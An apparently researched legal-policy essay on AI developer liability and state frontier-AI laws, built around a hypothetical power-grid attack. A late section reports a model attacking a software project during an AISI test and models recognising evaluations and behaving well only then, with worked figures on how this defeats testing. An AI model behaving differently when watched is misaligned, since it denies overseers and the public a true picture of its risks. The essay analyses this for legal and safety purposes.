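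New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a tougher bill. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a draft with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version sets lower fines and requires no outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the Act now closely tracks California's law. However, Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. If that power extends to testing methods, the office could require a new test without waiting for the legislature.

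Illinois brought audits back in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, but a developer whose promised tests are out of date may still pass.

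The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would give injured people a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

| Text | Status | Can an injured person sue under it? | Does a breach help prove negligence? | Must the tests stay current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Probably, for critical harms | Yearly review against industry best practices |
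| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Possibly, for catastrophic harms | Yearly review of the framework, with updates "as appropriate" |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No general right | Much as in California | Much as in California, unless the new office makes stricter rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | Much as in California, with audit results as further evidence | Yearly update of the framework |
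| AI LEAD Act | Proposed in 2025 | Yes | Less important, because the bill creates its own claim | A court would decide how safe the product had to be |

Although injured people cannot sue under the state laws, they may be able to cite a breach of them in a negligence claim. SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if lawmakers designed the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

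That condition will exclude most of the current claims. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The parents of one teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would struggle to rely on it. The breach must also be one that could cause injury, as skipping a promised test might but publishing a framework late would not. Developers therefore have a reason to promise fewer tests.

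### A better test six months after release

Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2028. In September, researchers publish a new evaluation showing that models of this type can help attack a power grid, a danger that older tests missed. The developer does not run the evaluation. In January 2029, an attacker uses the model to black out a city, and sixty people die.

If SB 1047 had become law, the developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards once a year, so it might not yet have missed a deadline. But the bill would also have prohibited developers from making a model available while the model posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have argued that the developer had been breaking this rule since September.

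Under SB 53, the developer largely decides for itself whether to adopt a new test. It must review its framework once a year, but it must publish a new summary of risks only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. New York's law is similar unless the new office intervenes, and in Illinois the auditor would compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. A developer that doesn't adopt the new test has probably complied with all three laws, unless it promised in its framework to adopt better methods. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a materially better method can itself trigger a new evaluation.

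The victims could still sue for negligence, because none of these laws replaces the ordinary duty of care. SB 53's findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This statement would help a claimant answer the argument that the legislature wanted only transparency, although it imposes no duty.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the main basis of AI liability. In the power-grid case, a jury would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the new test and acted on the result within four months. The developer could cite Choi's view that reasonable care does not extend to cutting-edge research. The victims could answer with Hand's formula, because the test probably cost very little compared with the harm it might have prevented.

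He would make some claims easier to prove. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, he thinks that alone should be enough for the victim's case to reach a jury, even without expert testimony on what the developer should have done differently. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could apply the rule when a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

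This rule would spare families like the Raines from having to identify the missing test. That matters because few experts outside the AI companies understand the technology well, and many of those have ties to the companies. The rule would do less for the power-grid victims, whose attacker got what he asked for from a model that was working normally.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to recognise a duty to prevent models from doing things that would be criminal or deliberately wrongful if a person did them, even if the only loss is financial. A company like Hugging Face could then recover the cost of a break-in more easily.

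### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, argues that negligence cannot deal with the most worrying failures, which he attributes to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). A court cannot blame a developer for omitting a reasonable precaution if none existed. Weil would therefore hold developers strictly liable. He would also allow punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the catastrophe.

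Under strict liability, nobody has to decide when the new test became compulsory. The developer pays for the blackout whether or not it ran the test, so it has a reason to adopt the test as soon as the expected savings exceed the cost. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, came close to this approach. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would let injured people who had not used the model sue its developer, even if the developer had been careful, as long as the model's actions would have counted as negligence or intentional wrongdoing if a person had done them.

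Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case instead claims "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". If the jury takes "state of the art" to mean the best available methods, not just what other developers did, OpenAI has set itself a demanding standard.

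Ramakrishnan's other objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do without rewarding them for all the good. If a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, its model will refuse such questions too often, and people who needed the information will lose out. Weil responds by proposing subsidies for beneficial AI, but a general subsidy would not remove the reason to refuse those questions, so Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger here. It is weaker against liability for helping someone attack a power grid, because few users have a good reason to want that help.

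### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Strict liability also works badly when a developer could not pay for the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table adds the expected costs, assuming that victims can recover no more than $5 billion.

| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost if strictly liable | Society's expected cost |
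|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Negligence can improve on this if juries require the advanced programme, because a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, while the basic programme would cost $60 million.

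On these figures, negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan concludes that it does so for both. If juries require the comprehensive programme, the developer still does better by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. The punitive damages Weil proposes could help, since they would make developers pay for near misses while they still have money.

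Ramakrishnan accepts that liability is not enough, partly because it discourages developers from investigating risks that outsiders cannot easily study. He wants regulators or independent experts to have legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. He also suggests several laws for legislatures to consider. Under one that bears directly on new tests, a developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe could owe extra damages for omitting a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The developer's directors could also be personally liable.

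In the power-grid case, one rival's use of the new evaluation could alone trigger the extra damages. That goes further than Hand, who asked both whether some tugs had radios and whether the radios were worth having. The rule would give developers a strong reason to watch each other's safety work. As with the Code of Practice, though, it should not extend to tests that a rival keeps secret.

### Approval from a private verifier

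Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, argued in late 2025 that courts define reasonable care too late and rely on judges and jurors who lack the necessary expertise. It wants experts to update standards of care constantly, and private bodies called independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Approval from one of these bodies would count in a developer's favour in a later lawsuit.

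According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 bill would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defendant from some liability if it followed a specified practice.

The outcome in the power-grid case would then depend on when the verifier updated its standard. If the verifier added the new evaluation in October 2028 and gave developers thirty days to use it, the developer would have lost its protection before the blackout. If the verifier instead revised its standard every March, the developer would still have been protected at the time of the January blackout, and the victims might have received nothing.

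A verifier can act much faster than a court, and developers would know what they had to do. But developers might prefer lenient verifiers. The American Association of Blood Banks had a similar conflict of interest, since its members saved money when it decided against a test. AI Frontiers also warns that state laws could face a shortage of qualified auditors and encourage "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making their systems safer.

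The rule in *Quintana* would reduce these problems. A verifier's approval would create a presumption of reasonable care, which claimants could rebut by showing that the verifier's standard omitted a readily available test that offered substantially better protection. Developers would have less certainty than under a complete shield, but verifiers would have a reason to update their standards as better tests appear. Fathom itself accepts that claimants need a chance to be heard in court.

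### Voluntary standards and the American Law Institute

Existing standards could also define reasonable testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not just by common practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. A claimant could cite a developer's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

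However, the framework is weak evidence about any particular test. Choi points out that it leaves metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". In the power-grid case, the developer would find no instruction in the framework to use the new evaluation by a given date.

Kierans and colleagues want the next version to make companies document how they decide between competing risks and why. Under that requirement, the developer would have had to record in autumn 2028 why it was not using the new test. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records also protect careful companies. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce an operator's liability.

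The American Law Institute has a project on civil liability for AI. Its blog, The ALI Adviser, has published a summary of Ramakrishnan's article, though this does not commit the institute to his views. The project could help settle general questions, such as whether an AI model is a product and who has to prove what, but a jury would still decide the power-grid case. The project is a poor way to choose tests because the institute takes years to draft a text and courts are free to ignore it.

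### Are outside evaluators becoming customary?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

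Arrangements that two companies began within weeks of each other do not establish an industry custom. Ramakrishnan names five companies that dominate the field, and the two arrangements differ in how much control the developer keeps. But a claimant could already use them to show that close outside scrutiny is feasible. If the outside evaluators find dangers that the companies' own staff missed, other developers will find it harder to justify not using such evaluators.

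Legislation could speed this up. SB 53's findings describe published safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and the law then made them compulsory. Embedded evaluators could also go from a voluntary practice to a legal requirement, especially once Illinois requires audits.

Even then, the custom would cover who examines a model but not which tests they run. It might also be weak evidence of care. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the evaluation groups, and that many of these people probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also depend on the companies for access, so they have a reason not to offend them.

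An embedded evaluator could, however, be the power-grid victims' best witness. If the evaluator had recommended the new test in October 2028 and the developer had refused, the victims could use the evaluator's testimony to prove that the developer knew about the test and had time to use it.

### Can anyone rely on the results?

A court or legislature should know whether an evaluation works before requiring it. New methods appear so often that a developer required to adopt each one immediately would spend much of its time replacing tests that nobody had yet validated. A short trial period is therefore reasonable, as it was for the blood banks.

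Some models can tell when someone is testing them, which is a harder problem. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

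This could make causation much harder to prove. The model from the previous section responds dangerously in one of every 200 long conversations. A developer that simulates 500 such conversations has a 92% chance of seeing at least one dangerous response. If the model recognises half of the simulations and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 71%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance falls to 22%, and the victim can no longer show that the test would probably have revealed the danger.

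A model's ability to recognise tests should not protect its developer from liability. A court could avoid that result by asking whether reasonable care required more realistic tests or closer monitoring of the model in ordinary use. A new evaluation that is harder for models to recognise may deserve quick adoption for that reason alone, even if it tests for a danger that older tests already cover.

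### Jurors and hindsight

Fathom says it would be hard for a future juror to decide whether an AI company chose its evaluations reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. The juror will know that someone died, and a test that looked speculative at the time may by then be routine. Fathom adds that the verdict will come too late for developers who need to know what reasonable care requires now.

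The law already forbids judging negligence by hindsight, as Lord Justice Denning insisted in *Roe*, but jurors find that rule hard to follow. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged it in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of those who knew that a flood had followed thought it negligent not to have taken it. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

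Ramakrishnan notes that besides instructing the jury, judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that no duty existed or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Choi's preferred standard, customary care, would direct the jury to what developers were doing at the time, but it would also protect an industry that was slow to adopt a good test. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that claims can take years or even decades, but regulators can also fall behind a fast-moving technology.

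Hindsight is less of a problem when a test appears after release, because the date of its publication is known. The power-grid jury would know that the developer had four months, and experts could explain how long the test and any repairs would have taken. Jurors might still overestimate how convincing the new method looked in September 2028. The best protection against that is a record from the time. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their own tests in enough detail for an expert to repeat them.
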